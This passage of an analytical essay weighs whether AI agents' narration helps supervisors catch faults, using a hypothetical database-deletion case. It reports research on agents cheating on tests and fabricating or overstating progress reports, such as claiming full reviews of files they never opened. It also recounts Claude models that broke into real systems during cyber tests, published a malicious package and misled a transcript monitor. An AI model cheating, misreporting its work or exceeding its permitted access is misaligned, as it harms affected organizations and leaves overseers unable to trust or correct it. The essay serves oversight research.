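Some evidence on *p* comes from tests of how often agents cheat on their tasks. But a cheat may do no damage, so the cheating rate can't be used as *p*. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 percent of its runs, which is another invented figure. For *p* to reach 0.2 percent, one cheat in five would have to be a serious fault. If every cheat were a $50,000 fault, narration would be worth $100 per migration, five times the cost of reading it.

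Test tasks may also tempt an agent more than ordinary work does, which would make the measured rates too high. But the tests don't cover honest mistakes. If an agent mistakenly attributes two timeouts to a busy server, the invoices are still lost, even though the agent may not have cheated by anyone's definition.

Definitions and counting methods matter too. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating in an evaluation if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Another language model reads each run, including the reasoning, and flags cheating. It may miss some, so the institute treats the results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar review tool on agent evaluations and had people check the successful cheats it found. NIST says its figures show what the tool detected and are not absolute claims about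 any model.

A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring if agents are becoming more capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even at a constant rate, because more capable models could find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. In the test, this would raise *L* and lower *d*.

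A company's own record is more relevant than a cheating rate from someone else's tests, but it takes a long time to become informative. If one migration in 500 has a serious fault on average, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of the first 500 will. The company would need about 1,500 migrations without a serious fault before it could be fairly confident that the rate was below 0.2 percent.

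### Acting before call 100

Much of the uncertainty is in *d*, and call 100 is a hard case because the deletion is permanent and takes seconds. A report sent afterward can't save the table, so its *d* is zero. It may still reduce the damage, since someone who learns of the deletion at once can start rebuilding the invoices from other records, and it may prevent the same mistake next month.

Announcing the deletion beforehand helps only if someone has time to read the announcement and act, and nobody does if it arrives together with the command. If the agent reports the second failed count at call 80, the supervisor has ten minutes to step in. That report could be worth more than the announcement of the deletion, though it sounds much less alarming.

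*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study published by the research institute Data & Society, helps explain what *d* depends on. It argues that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can do and where it fails, observing enough of its actions, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. Builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and to neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what an agent has done.

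These requirements multiply. Imagine that the report has an 80 percent chance of containing the warning sign, that the supervisor has a 50 percent chance of noticing it and then a 50 percent chance of understanding it, and that the software will certainly hold the deletion until someone answers. Then

d = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

If the deletion goes ahead at once, the last number is close to zero, and so is *d*, however good the sentence.

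Even at call 100, the value of a report depends partly on what the supervisor knows. The agent wrote that row counts matched on 41 tables. A supervisor who knows that the database has 42 tables can see the problem, but one who doesn't will probably be reassured.

Passi and Singh saw something similar in a computational biology lab that was testing coding agents. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. A report that it had "computed average speed with the light on and off" would have sounded fine. The team found the shortcut only by going back over how the agent had produced the result, and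 recognized it as a fault because they knew how such an analysis should go.

Even someone watching the results appear could have missed another error. The work involved both Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. An agent that overlooks the difference shifts every label by one video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

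Complete records alone don't solve the problem. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At three words a second, reading them would take about 40 minutes. They recommend "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that builders should pick out the signs of failure that a person can still act on. In the lab, one such sign was a graph of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate, so a biologist can tell at a glance if something has gone wrong. In the migration, a count of verified tables, such as "41 of 42", could also make a problem easy to spot.

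The lab's team mostly examined finished runs, so the fieldwork is more direct evidence of how people miss faults than of how well anyone can stop a live agent. Passi and Singh argue for the four requirements as a framework, but they didn't measure how much each one adds.

They also worry about who takes the blame. People who supervise agents without the means to do it properly can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others shaped. A supervisor who received "I'm removing the old copy" at 14:50:07 would look responsible for a deletion that nobody could have stopped by then. A company may like having that record, but the record doesn't increase *d*.

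A report also adds less if something else would have caught the fault anyway. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 incidents in which agents both overreached and deceived. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. If a company already has software checking the log as the agent works, narration will help it catch fewer additional faults.

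### What watching does to the work

The calculation so far assumes that *p* stays the same whether or not anyone is watching, but there is good evidence from a factory that watching people can make their work worse.

In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone plant in southern China, designed so that managers could see across the whole floor. He placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers, and only three managers knew who they were. The other workers taught the students faster ways of doing the job, then taught them to switch back to the official way whenever a manager came into view. With one of these methods, workers could apply bar-code stickers at least four times as fast. Workers hid such methods because they expected trouble for breaking the rules, or because explaining an improvement to managers took too much effort.

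Required reports also became less reliable. One production line had a board showing its hourly output, and the figures were suspiciously perfect. A student noticed that the man who recorded them wrote 240 every time without looking at the count on the screen.

Bernstein returned to run an experiment. At a worker's suggestion, he hung curtains around two of the plant's 16 similar lines for five months. Output on those lines rose from 216 to 240 working units an hour, while output on the others stayed at about 218. Estimates that allow for differences between lines put the gain closer to 15 units, or about 7 percent. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines had curtains. The workers said they could now fix small problems on the spot, try ideas before having to justify them, and avoid outside interruptions.

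With the curtains up, managers couldn't watch the work, but they could still see its results because engineers could follow each line's output electronically.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gives a theoretical reason why that distinction matters. In his model, an expert cares only about appearing able, and the boss can't tie pay to results. The expert chooses between two actions, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Half of all experts are able. An able expert always judges correctly when A is right, but only half the time when B is right. A weak expert judges correctly half the time in either case.

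Choosing A therefore makes an expert look able. When the boss sees only whether the choice succeeded, experts follow their own judgment and are right five-eighths of the time. If the boss can also see the choice itself, they choose A whatever their judgment, and are right half the time.

Watching can be harmless, even in this model. If able experts mistook B for A no more than a quarter of the time, instead of half, they would follow their judgment even when the boss was watching. The boss would get decisions as good as those made unwatched and learn more about which experts were able. Watching does harm when one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other.

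Prat concludes that observing actions is safer when people can also observe the consequences, and that actions are often best kept private until their consequences are known. This advice is hard to apply to a live task, because the consequence of call 100 is the loss the supervisor wants to prevent.

Judging by results also causes problems when some mistakes cost far more than others. *Costly transparency* shows that an expert whose results are visible may favor the action most likely to be right, which can leave the principal worse off. If nine timeouts in ten are harmless, an agent that maximizes how often it is right will ignore them all and delete the old copy, even though pausing costs a few dollars and one wrong deletion costs $50,000.

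Some of these mechanisms apply less to AI agents, which have no job to protect and can explain an unusual step in seconds. Interruptions still apply, because a supervisor may stop a sensible command that looks unfamiliar. Conformism might also apply if a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its visible work, which rewards steps that merely look competent. That pressure comes from training, so a supervisor can't remove it by no longer asking for narration.

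If the agent worked silently, the supervisor would still have the action log, so the agent would not have the equivalent of a curtain. Bernstein's and Prat's findings apply to any observation of actions, so anyone who uses them against narration has to explain why they don't count equally against the log, which few supervisors of a production database would give up.

A modest change in behavior would still matter a great deal. If nobody would stop a fault without the report, and *p*′ is the chance of a fault when the agent has to report, the saving is

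p × L − p′ × (1 − d) × L

With the earlier figures and no change in behavior, this comes to $20. If reporting makes the agent more careful and cuts the fault rate by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15 percent, the saving doubles to $40. If reporting raises the rate by a quarter, the supervisor spends 12 minutes reading and saves nothing. A company would need thousands of rehearsals to find out which is true of its own agent, because the fault is rare and the difference is small. It could also look for changes in more common behavior, such as how often the agent repeats a failed check.

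Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* builds on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency make people conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. This effect of being watched applies more to narration than to the log, because narration often gives reasons and the log doesn't. A supervisor who relies on "row counts match, so I'm removing the old copy" is trusting the agent's account of why it acted.

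## Whether an agent's reports show a supervisor what went wrong

The break-even test assumed that a report had an 80 percent chance of containing the warning sign, which may be too high for real agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers with the records of the work. In 162 of the reports (37 percent), at least one claim was false or went further than the records supported.

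These reports made about six checkable claims each, and a sentence of narration usually makes one or two, so a rate per claim would be more useful here. Yang and colleagues don't give one, but the accuracy figures for their automatic checker imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Narration might be more faithful, since describing the last tool call is easier than summarizing an hour's work. The developers in the sample had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

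An agent's report can mislead a supervisor if the agent describes work it never did, leaves out something important, or is mistaken. Even an accurate and complete report doesn't help if nobody reads it in time.

### Invented progress and omissions

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents claim to have read files they never opened. They gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report what its review had covered. They used the agent's tool calls to determine which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it, which is a lenient standard.

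In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 68 percent, the agent left at least one file unopened. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it did open every file, more than half of its claims of a complete review were false.

Models differed in how they misled the reader. Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in one other. xAI's Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 54. Both admitted the gap in about a quarter of their incomplete runs. A supervisor who checked only for false statements would think Grok's reports were much safer than they were.

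The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that did not open every file missed more of them. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their readers knew the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest.

If migrating agents disclosed gaps as rarely as these agents did, the 80 percent in the break-even test would fall to about 20. Narration would then break even only if at least one migration in 125 had a serious fault, instead of one in 500. That is probably too pessimistic, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, as simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they judged final reports, not updates written during the work. Still, an agent that doesn't mention 12 unread files could just as easily fail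 to mention a table it hadn't counted.

### Checking each claim against a result

Anthropic's remedy for made-up progress reports from Claude Fable 5 is an instruction telling the model to check each claim against a tool result from the same session before reporting it, and to state what it hasn't yet verified and which steps it skipped. Anthropic says this "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to elicit them.

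If so, the model must have fabricated some reports without the instruction, often enough for Anthropic to notice the difference. But Anthropic gives no figures, and its description would fit a drop from 40 percent to 2 percent or from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. The 39 false claims that Smyth and colleagues found in Fable 5's reviews suggest that the problem can be common without such an instruction, but those came from different tasks, so the two results can't serve as a before-and-after comparison.

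The instruction should work best on claims that are entirely made up, because an agent that looks for evidence of work it never did won't find any. It may work less well when a real result appears to support the claim. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69 percent, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes after making real changes and passing real tests.

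One of these cases was a database migration. The agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered tables all got the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code skipped the indexes for any table that already had a composite key (one made up of several columns), and the tests didn't cover that situation. Another agent pushed a repair to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy." The previous version had passed the health check, but the new one hadn't started.

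Both agents could have cited a tool result. The agent at call 100 could have too, since row counts did match on 41 tables. The instruction to report anything unverified would lead that agent to report the 42nd table only if it still considered the invoices unverified after blaming a busy server.

Neither research team tried to establish whether agents meant to mislead anyone, though a sincere error can do as much damage as a lie.

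The records often contain enough to expose an error. Yang and colleagues' checker, built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the log of the work that preceded it. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60 percent when the researchers just asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. These figures leave out errors that can't be identified from the records, because the researchers used the same records to decide which claims were unfaithful.

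### A reasonable process and a wrong answer

People have to check reports without such a tool, usually while doing something else. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

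In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the system's usual display. It showed the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Nine of the 12 participants complained that this material was wordy, repetitive or hard to understand.

People also missed errors. One person ordering food believed the agent's report that it had added three items to the cart, when the cart held only two. That was the only failure in nine attempts at the task. People and agent together failed in five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and in ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium.

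In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this assumption, one because the system flagged it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

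For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries of finished tasks and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct:

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers people recognized | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification with links to evidence | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
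| Specification | What a correct answer required, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design used different tasks, so these differences are only a rough guide. People's explanations for their mistakes may be more informative. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable or close to what they would have done. The migration has the same problem, because a careful engineer would also copy the tables, compare the counts and then delete the old copy, and the error is in one step that the agent didn't finish.

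Participants found the specification hard to connect to the agent's work and went back to the full account more often. But they liked its list of assumptions, and they wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which a list of completed actions doesn't show well.

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full account. The interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with this interface and with the original display, and had about five minutes for each.

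When people spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the old. The detailed results imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old interface.

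The new interface also gave people false confidence. With the old display, their average confidence was 5.1 out of 7 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so their doubts were a useful sign. With the new interface, their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was 4.8, about the same as when they accepted a right one. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for anyone who plans to rely on a supervisor's sense that something is off.

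Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed it as met. A clear summary of a mistaken report may make the mistake more convincing.

These participants were judging finished work and had been told to look for errors. Even the faster time, nearly four minutes, is much too slow to stop the deletion at call 100 unless the software holds it.

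### Why evidence about reasoning traces doesn't carry over

The agent in the migration wrote about the invoices only in its reasoning trace, so a supervisor might prefer to read the trace or have another model monitor it.

There is some evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions and final answers than when they could also read its reasoning. The models have an unusual design that reuses the same layers several times as they process text. In several examples from a small model, the reasoning spelled out how a cue in the question had led to the answer, but the final answer left this out even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and don't treat them as evidence of deliberate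 concealment.

Traces are incomplete too. A common test plants a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Richard Young, 2026) used similar hints with 12 open-weight models, most of them newer. The rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. They also depend on how they are measured, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 13 percentage points.

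According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a reasoning trace can help a monitor spot dangerous behavior even if it doesn't fully reflect how the model reached its decision. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes whether a trace helps a monitor, whether it reflects how the model reached its decision, and whether it matches what the model finally does. For example, a model could plan something safe in its trace and then do something harmful.

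None of these rates measures how faithful narration is, because a model chooses what to narrate with a reader in mind. The final answers in hint tests are a closer comparison because they are also written for a reader. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning in 88 percent of cases but in the answer in only 33 percent. They appeared only in the reasoning in 55 percent of cases and only in the answer in 0.5 percent.

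The gap varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, mentioned the hint in none of its 819 answers but in 93 percent of its traces. Models were fairly open about following a professor's opinion, but when the hint came from unauthorized information, they mentioned it only in their reasoning in 63 percent of cases. Young suggests that training on final answers may teach models to leave out influences that would look suspicious, but the study didn't test this. The study also used a keyword search to find mentions, and a long trace has many more chances to contain a keyword than a short answer does.

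The comparison with narration is also limited in the other direction, because hint tests are about why a model chose an answer, while most narration describes what an agent did, which a supervisor can check in the action log. Low rates in these tests are a reason to doubt that an agent has given its full reasons when it writes "so I'm removing the old copy," but not to doubt its report that row counts matched on 41 tables.

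### Seven runs that nobody stopped

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

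Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of these incidents. The transcripts, which combine the models' reasoning with their tool calls and results, showed the attacks in detail. The assessment doesn't cover a separate incident that UK AISI reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

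In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the text on its assigned target, so it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website was real and that it had found 433 real users. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, carried on, and later deleted a user's account. About 95 actions separated the discovery from the deletion. At an even pace, they would have taken between half an hour and an hour and a half, which is plenty of time for a supervisor who had read that the users were real to intervene.

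No such supervisor seems to have existed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the earliest of the first three incidents to April. Anthropic found them on July 24, the day after it began reviewing old transcripts in response to OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about the misconfiguration, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

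The fourth incident happened in January but went unnoticed until August, because the July search had missed some of the transcripts. An accurate record of the attack existed for about seven months without anyone acting on it. More detailed narration would have made no difference unless a person or software had been reading it.

### When the agent's account is wrong

Claude Mythos 5's run is a harder case because its account would probably have reassured a reader. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, so that its fictional target would download it. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI's automated security removed the package within an hour.

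Between choosing this plan and publishing the package, Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions, about 70 percent of the run. Even if the run lasted only ten hours, that would be about seven hours at a steady pace. A supervisor had far longer to step in than the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's data.

But the reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Mythos 5 noticed that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet," then rejected the idea one action later. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only 1 percent of its actions. If Mythos 5 had narrated its work, it would probably have told its supervisor that it was uploading a package to a simulated site.

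Anthropic also reran the model from just before it committed to the plan. When Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, the model said it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. But the model still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of runs, about as often as before, so what it said was a poor guide to what it did, as with the agent in the cooking game.

Mythos 5's answers also varied with who was expected to read them. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, but it is a direct sign that a model may tell a supervisor less than it would write elsewhere.

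Anthropic gave the model's account too much weight at first. In July, it wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, after more experiments, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased toward that view, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic made this mistake even though it had the full transcript and didn't face the pressure to decide within seconds that the supervisor of a live task might face.

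These runs were unusual because the tests told the models to attack something and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. Anthropic considers similar behavior unlikely in ordinary use. It was assessing its own models, although it has given METR access for an independent investigation.

Anthropic then tested whether an automatic monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would have caught the attacks. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent.

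The result was the opposite for an unreleased research model that broke into another company's system after losing its assigned target. The model eventually concluded in its reasoning that the company was real, and stopped. The monitor caught the attack when it could read the reasoning but flagged nothing when it saw only the instructions, tool calls and results. A supervisor might therefore have missed this attack by relying on the action log, and Mythos 5's by relying on the agent's account.

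## Which reports a supervisor could require

Neither the agent's account nor the action log is enough alone, so a supervisor may want more than one kind of report. The agent could give a plan at the start, a sentence before every call, updates only when it finds something or changes direction, or a report at the end. The software could also keep a log for people to read when they need it, and hold irreversible steps until the supervisor approves them.

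The ratings below are judgments rather than measurements, and apply to the database migration with one supervisor and one agent. The rating for dependence on the agent's honesty also covers dependence on the agent being right.

| Requirement | Burden on the agent | Burden on the reader | Dependence on the agent's honesty | In time to prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence before every action | Low to moderate: 120 sentences and some risk of stopping early | High: 12 minutes of reading | High | Rarely, because the action follows at once |
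| Updates only on a finding or change of direction | Low | Low | Very high, because the agent decides what to report | Sometimes |
| A plan at the start | Low | Low | Moderate | Yes, for faults in the plan itself |
| A pause for approval before irreversible steps | Low, but the work waits for an answer | Moderate: a few minutes of checking | Low if software enforces the pause, high if the agent decides when to pause | Yes |
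| An automatic action log, read as needed | None | None until someone reads it, then high | Very low | Only if someone reads it during the work |
| A final report | Low | Low | High | No |

### Six requirements at call 100

If the agent writes a sentence before every call, the supervisor reads "I'm removing the old copy" as the deletion starts. Earlier sentences might have helped, because the second count of the invoices failed at about call 80. But each sentence describes what the agent is about to do, so the supervisor would probably have seen "Counting rows in invoices" and then "Counting rows in invoices again," with no mention of the timeouts. A very attentive supervisor might have wondered why the agent was counting twice.

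If the supervisor had asked for updates only on findings, the agent would have sent none, because it blamed the timeouts on a busy server and didn't consider them a finding. A more specific rule, requiring an update whenever a check fails, would work better. The agent would have to report the timeouts even if it thought the cause was harmless, and the supervisor would have ten minutes or more to respond.

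A plan arrives 50 minutes before the deletion, when nothing has gone wrong with the invoices. It might list three steps: copy all tables, compare row counts, and remove the old copy. A supervisor who reads this can take the deletion out of the task or tell the agent to keep the old copy for a week. Either change would save the invoices even if nobody noticed the failed counts.

The action log contains both timeouts, but it can help only if a person or a program reads it before call 100. The final report comes too late to save the table.

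Only the pause delays the deletion long enough for someone to check it. But a supervisor who reads "Row counts match on 41 tables. Remove the old copy?" may well approve. A better request would include the fact that the agent has verified 41 of 42 tables and, after two timeouts, has not verified the invoices. With a little custom code, the software could take those figures from the log, so they wouldn't depend on what the agent chose to mention.

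A supervisor can instruct the agent to pause before destructive steps. Anthropic warns that without guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 might take steps that are hard to reverse, and suggests telling it to ask first. The suggested wording includes "dropping database tables" as an example. The same model deleted PocketOS's database. The instruction works only if the agent recognizes that a step is destructive and then does as it was told.

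Software can enforce the pause instead. In its advice on agents that handle money, Anthropic says its suggested instructions guide Claude but don't enforce anything, so a person should approve each call to any tool that can move money. If an agent must never pay anyone, Anthropic recommends giving it a tool that queues payments for a person to release, and no tool that moves money. Similarly, the migration agent could file a request to delete the old copy, and only the supervisor's account would have permission to delete it.

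Instructions and enforcement can interfere with each other. Suppose an agent's only payment tool holds each payment until a person approves it. The person sees a request only after the agent calls the tool, so an agent that obeys an instruction never to send payments will never produce a request to review.

The software also has to recognize which calls are dangerous. PocketOS lost its data through a call to its cloud provider. A rule covering only ordinary database commands would not have stopped that call. Taking away the agent's permission to delete is safer than listing every command that could delete something.

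### What Anthropic suggests

Anthropic offers a sample instruction for Claude Opus 5, which tends to narrate a lot. Under this instruction, the model says in one sentence what it is about to do, then makes its first tool call. After that, it gives a brief update only when it finds something important or changes direction. When it finishes, it begins by saying what happened or what it found.

Claude Fable 5.1 tends to be terse, so Anthropic suggests an instruction for developers who want more updates, for example in pair programming. Under this instruction, the model writes an opening line, brief updates during the work, and a closing recap that makes sense to someone who reads nothing else. Anthropic recommends much the same schedule for a talkative model. On that schedule, the supervisor of the migration might get five or six messages instead of 120.

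This schedule depends on the agent to decide what is important, which the agent in the migration got wrong. Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in code review, where Claude Opus 5 may take an instruction to report only serious problems literally and report less. Anthropic advises asking it to report everything and filtering the results in a separate pass. A supervisor could likewise have the agent record every failed check and let software or another person decide which ones matter.

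Anthropic wants pauses to be rare as well. Its instruction for Claude Fable 5 limits them to destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide. In those cases, the model should ask its question and end the turn. Under this instruction, the model should pause before the deletion at call 100 but not before copying table 17.

Another of Anthropic's instructions addresses the error in the migration almost exactly. Before running a command that changes a system's state, such as a deletion, the model should check that the evidence supports that specific action, because what looks like a familiar failure "may have a different cause." This check takes none of the supervisor's time, but the agent has to catch its own mistake.

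Even a well-chosen update may not reach the supervisor intact. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, several current Claude models write at most one progress update before each tool call and can skip any of them. The developer's software receives a summary of the update, normally a sentence or two, and sometimes nothing. A company that requires a sentence for every call therefore can't rely on these updates alone. A summary could also leave out a detail such as "41 of 42."

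The separate tool for messages to the user avoids that problem, because the software displays exactly what the model wrote. Anthropic lists progress updates with specific numbers as one use of the tool. But Claude Fable 5 rarely uses it unless its instructions specify when, so the supervisor would have to list the occasions, such as whenever a table fails its check. The software acknowledges each message and the agent keeps working, so a warning has no effect unless someone reads it.

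Supervisors may also see less of the work than the agent assumes. Anthropic notes that Claude Fable 5.1 may run a command to "show" the user output that the product never displays. It advises developers to tell the model when only it can see the output, and to have it put anything the user needs in its reply. Otherwise, an agent might print a list of uncounted tables and assume the supervisor has seen it.

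### Asking the agent for its reasons

At call 100, a supervisor would want to know why the agent thinks it can delete the old copy, but some ways of asking are likely to fail. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a safety classifier may decline requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning. Typical triggers include a scratchpad the model must fill in before answering, a running log of its reasoning, and a "reasoning" field in a tool's input.

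That last trigger would be easy to set off by accident. A company might add a required "reasoning" field to its deletion tool, hoping for a justification with every request, and get refusals instead. Anthropic still allows requests for short explanations, summaries of actions, and the evidence behind a result. A field for evidence, such as the row count of each table, would be safer, and also more useful because the supervisor could compare it with the log.

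Anthropic's automatic fallback has no recommended model for this kind of refusal, so the refusal stands under the default routing. The company advises changing the prompt instead of retrying. A refusal could stop a live task halfway through, so it is worth finding the problem in a rehearsal.

Anthropic guards the reasoning because other developers can use it to train their own models without permission, a practice known as distillation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a model trained this way can gain capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to reach Claude at scale. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make its models hard to copy. A summary of actions is presumably much less useful for distillation, because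 it leaves out how the model decided what to do.

These protections also limit what supervisors can see. In the migration, the agent mentioned the timeouts only in its reasoning trace. Developers can ask for a summary of the reasoning, but a different model writes it, and no setting returns the original text. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but "Invoices timed out twice, probably load" may or may not count as one.

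### Narration by a second model

Another model can write the narration for the agent. Jon Udell's *Agents that narrate their work are the best team players* describes Bram, his tool for working with coding agents. Earlier versions displayed the agent's tool calls and results in a tidier form. Udell found that this added little, because a reader still had to work out what each command was for. Bram now passes the commands, filenames and line numbers to Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which turns them into statements of what the agent is trying to do.

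In Udell's sample from July 2026, a dense log-search command becomes a line about filtering the log for certain events after five o'clock. Another line reads, "Verify bram process and binary timestamps to confirm recent startup." Command names, such as `awk` and `grep`, appear beside each description.

This way, the agent writes no extra text, so it can't end its turn by mistake in the middle of an update, and even the work of a model that writes very little gets a full narration. The company pays for 120 short requests to a small model instead. The supervisor still has to read a line for every call, but each line is much easier to understand than the command.

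The narration also depends less on the agent's honesty, because it is based on the agent's calls. If an agent claims to have counted 42 tables but made only 41 successful counts, the claim doesn't enter the narration. Some of the agent's own words can still get in, because commands may contain comments. A small model that reads `# all tables verified` inside a command might repeat it as a fact.

A second model can add its own errors, particularly about purpose. A command shows what the agent did, but the narrator often has to infer why. At call 100, it might turn `dropdb --host=old-db customers` into "Remove old database after successful migration," although nothing in the command shows that the migration succeeded. The narrator can also leave out a crucial detail. If the agent typed the new server's name by mistake, "Remove customers database" would be true but wouldn't show that the database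 was removed from the wrong server.

The usefulness of the second model's reports depends heavily on its input. If it received only the commands, it would describe two counts of the invoices without mentioning that both failed. If it also received the results, it could write "Count of invoices timed out again," which would be more useful than anything the agent wrote for the supervisor. Udell's description of Haiku's input doesn't mention results.

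Timing is a problem here too. Waiting for the description before running each call slows the work, but if the software runs the call at once, the description of the deletion may appear after the old copy is gone. Udell calls the feature transformative but gives no figures on how often the descriptions are wrong. A supervisor using such a tool should have easy access to the full command.

### What the EU AI Act requires

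The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these systems include stand-alone ones used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Moving an ordinary company's customer database probably isn't a high-risk use, but screening job applicants could be.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* page, the logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. An action log is the natural way to meet this requirement, and a narration is a poor substitute because the agent writes it and can leave things out.

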